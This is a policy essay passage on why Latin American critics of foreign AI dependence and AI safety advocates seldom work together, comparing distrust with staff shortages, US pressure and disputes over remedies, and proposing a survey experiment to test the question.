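Some people who warn about AI also want the United States to win the race to build it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries the benefits in return for their support. To a sovereignty critic, that is an offer of dependence. But Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute and one of the safety movement's best-known campaigners, attacked the plan within weeks in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that nobody would be able to control what the winning coalition built. Critics who treat Amodei's view as the whole movement's are therefore mistaken.

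The final grievance is exclusion. At the New Delhi launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described his country as the only Global South member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and called the new network "timely but also late". But no Latin American government runs an institute that could join, so the region's absence may reflect a lack of preparation at home as much as exclusion.

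Alison Gillwald, a South African researcher, questions the coalition of middle powers that Tallinn's panel hoped for. In *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance* (2026), Gillwald asks what such a group would offer poorer countries that BRICS doesn't, and notes that Western middle powers did nothing when the United States shut South Africa out of this year's G20. This is distrust in the strict sense because it rests on how possible allies behaved. The example is African, and Gillwald is writing about Canada and other governments rather than AI safety groups, but Brazil belongs to BRICS and could draw the same conclusion.

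### What safety advocates think of sovereignty

There is much less evidence of distrust among safety advocates. Their arguments about racing and coups could lead them to fear that "sovereign AI" will add another competitor to the race, or that presidents will invoke sovereignty to keep outsiders from examining how they use AI. But safety advocates who voice either fear about Latin America are hard to find, and the first would be misplaced because Latam-GPT is so far behind the frontier.

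The distraction charge has caused more visible irritation, mainly in the United States. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned about AI, CNN asked him about earlier critics inside the company, including Timnit Gebru. He said their concerns were less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who is now president of the Signal Foundation, publicly rebuked him for not supporting those colleagues when they took risks. She argued that the real danger was the companies controlling AI.

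Safety advocates closer to Latin America, including the researcher who drew the map, seem more conciliatory. Someone who has studied the choices facing newcomers to AI safety in Chile responded that the strongest opportunities are still in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union. That judgement is about where a career does the most good and involves no suspicion of sovereignty critics, but safety advocates who follow it will rarely meet one.

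### Simpler explanations

The most obvious explanation other than distrust is a shortage of people. Two of the region's best-known training programmes in AI safety, the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The oldest efforts on the researcher's map began only in 2022, and no university in the region has a laboratory devoted to technical AI safety. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also eliminated money that would have paid for outreach in Latin America.

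The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members, is probably the largest group left. It runs courses and a six-month scholarship, and its members publish research, much of it from short competitions. Buenos Aires is a good place to find mathematicians but a poor place to find allies in government, because President Milei wants foreign AI companies to invest and has shown little interest in restraining them. Many of the most influential sovereignty critics are in Brazil.

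More people might not be enough for an alliance, which would also need someone to ask them for something specific. A Brazilian who has worked on AI's effects for about three years responded to the map by calling the country's debate unfocused, mixing an AI law, a national strategy, disinformation and social media. This person blamed the government's unclear goals and said it was hard to contribute without a specific request.

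US pressure and the wish for investment explain governments' behaviour better than distrust does. India, the summit's host, joined Washington's Pax Silica initiative on 20 February, the same day as the two safety meetings. Google and Microsoft used the summit to publicise commitments of $15 billion and $17.5 billion to AI infrastructure. India therefore had good reason to keep UN regulation out of the Declaration, and Brazil had good reason to sign anyway because it had already suffered American tariffs. But these pressures on governments don't prevent campaigners in São Paulo and Buenos Aires from contacting each other.

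Some disagreements would remain even if the two sides trusted and understood each other. Görgen criticises the Declaration for omitting compulsory licensing of AI models, in which a government makes a company share an invention for a fee, as some governments have done with medicines. Sovereignty critics would see this as a way to break a monopoly, but many safety advocates would consider forcing Anthropic to hand over Mythos among the most dangerous things a government could do.

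### An American coalition

In the United States, AI safety advocates and critics of corporate power have both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration, published in March, calls for "No AI Monopolies" and "No Superintelligence Race", as well as legal liability for developers, protection for children and democratic control over AI's effects on work.

Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaign against corporate power, signed it. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI signed from the safety side. Whittaker signed three years after rebuking Hinton. Tegmark also signed, as did the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone.

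The list of organisations may not be fully reliable, since one entry is "Self". It includes two Brazilian names, the federal university UFRGS and the civic group Derrubando Muros, but the university's entry may just be an employee's affiliation.

The coalition partly depended on leaving hard questions unanswered. Breaking up monopolies could create more competitors and speed up the AI race, and the declaration does not explain how to avoid that. The Project Liberty Institute signed the declaration but added a note that the provisions on liability and on keeping AI competitive would need more work.

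The groups had also gained practice at working together in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Unions, child-safety campaigners, consumer groups and AI safety organisations all had state laws they wanted to protect, so they could oppose the proposal without agreeing on which risk was worst. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

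These American groups had paid staff, large memberships and senators who wanted their votes. Latin American campaigners have fewer of these advantages, and none of them votes for the officials who supervise OpenAI. They also want their countries to depend less on another country's companies. The American declaration objects to unaccountable companies but doesn't mention this dependence, because most of the people who wrote it live in the country where the companies are.

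Brazil's unfinished AI law could give sovereignty critics and safety advocates a shared target, as American groups had in 2025. Sovereignty critics could ask for a right to inspect foreign systems, and safety advocates could ask for a duty to report dangerous behaviour during testing. Both would need support from the same deputies, and they could work together without agreeing on whether superintelligence is likely.

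### Telling distrust from everything else

The lack of joint work is weak evidence for distrust, because the other explanations predict it too. Suppose someone begins by thinking distrust and a shortage of people are equally likely to be the main obstacle. If there was a 95% chance of seeing so little joint work under distrust and a 90% chance under a shortage, the probability of distrust becomes

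0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

It has hardly moved from 50%. More useful evidence would show what happens when one obstacle goes away and the others remain. The table lists what should help in each case.

| Main obstacle | What should help most |
|---|---|
| Distrust | The same proposal from a sponsor the critics already trust |
| Few people and institutions | Permanent jobs and funding |
| US pressure or the wish for investment | Alliances among campaigners instead of governments |
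| Disagreement about remedies | A different proposal |

The Red Lines call comes closest to such a test. Its organisers included an openly declared AI safety centre, yet LAPIN, Digital Futures Lab and two former Latin American presidents signed. The organisers say the word "extinction" would have put off most leaders and organisations. This suggests that the signatories, at least, cared more about the proposal's content than its sponsor. The American declaration also suggests this, since Whittaker and Public Citizen backed a text that the Future of Life Institute publishes among its own open letters.

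However, signing a letter requires much less trust than sharing money or staff for several years, and lists of signatories leave out anyone who refused. Data Privacy Brasil and ITS-Rio are not among the organisations behind the Red Lines call. They may have distrusted the organisers, disliked the text or never received an invitation.

The best evidence of distrust is the Brazilian researcher's report that local institutions are wary of safety funding, along with the complaints from Data Privacy Brasil and Gillwald. These show that suspicion exists and is sometimes justified, but they include no case of anyone turning down a joint project because of who was behind it. The closed programmes and missing laboratories are easy to verify, and they would limit joint work even if the critics trusted safety advocates completely. Distrust therefore seems to be a secondary obstacle between campaigners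 and a minor one between governments.

A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could show members of Latin American digital-rights groups the same proposal for independent testing of AI models, telling half of them that it came from the Future of Life Institute and the other half that it came from a respected Brazilian organisation. To detect a difference between 40% and 60% support reliably, each half would need about

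16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2² = 100

people. If support hardly changed with the sponsor's name, safety advocates should spend less effort on their reputation in the region and more on paying people to work there.
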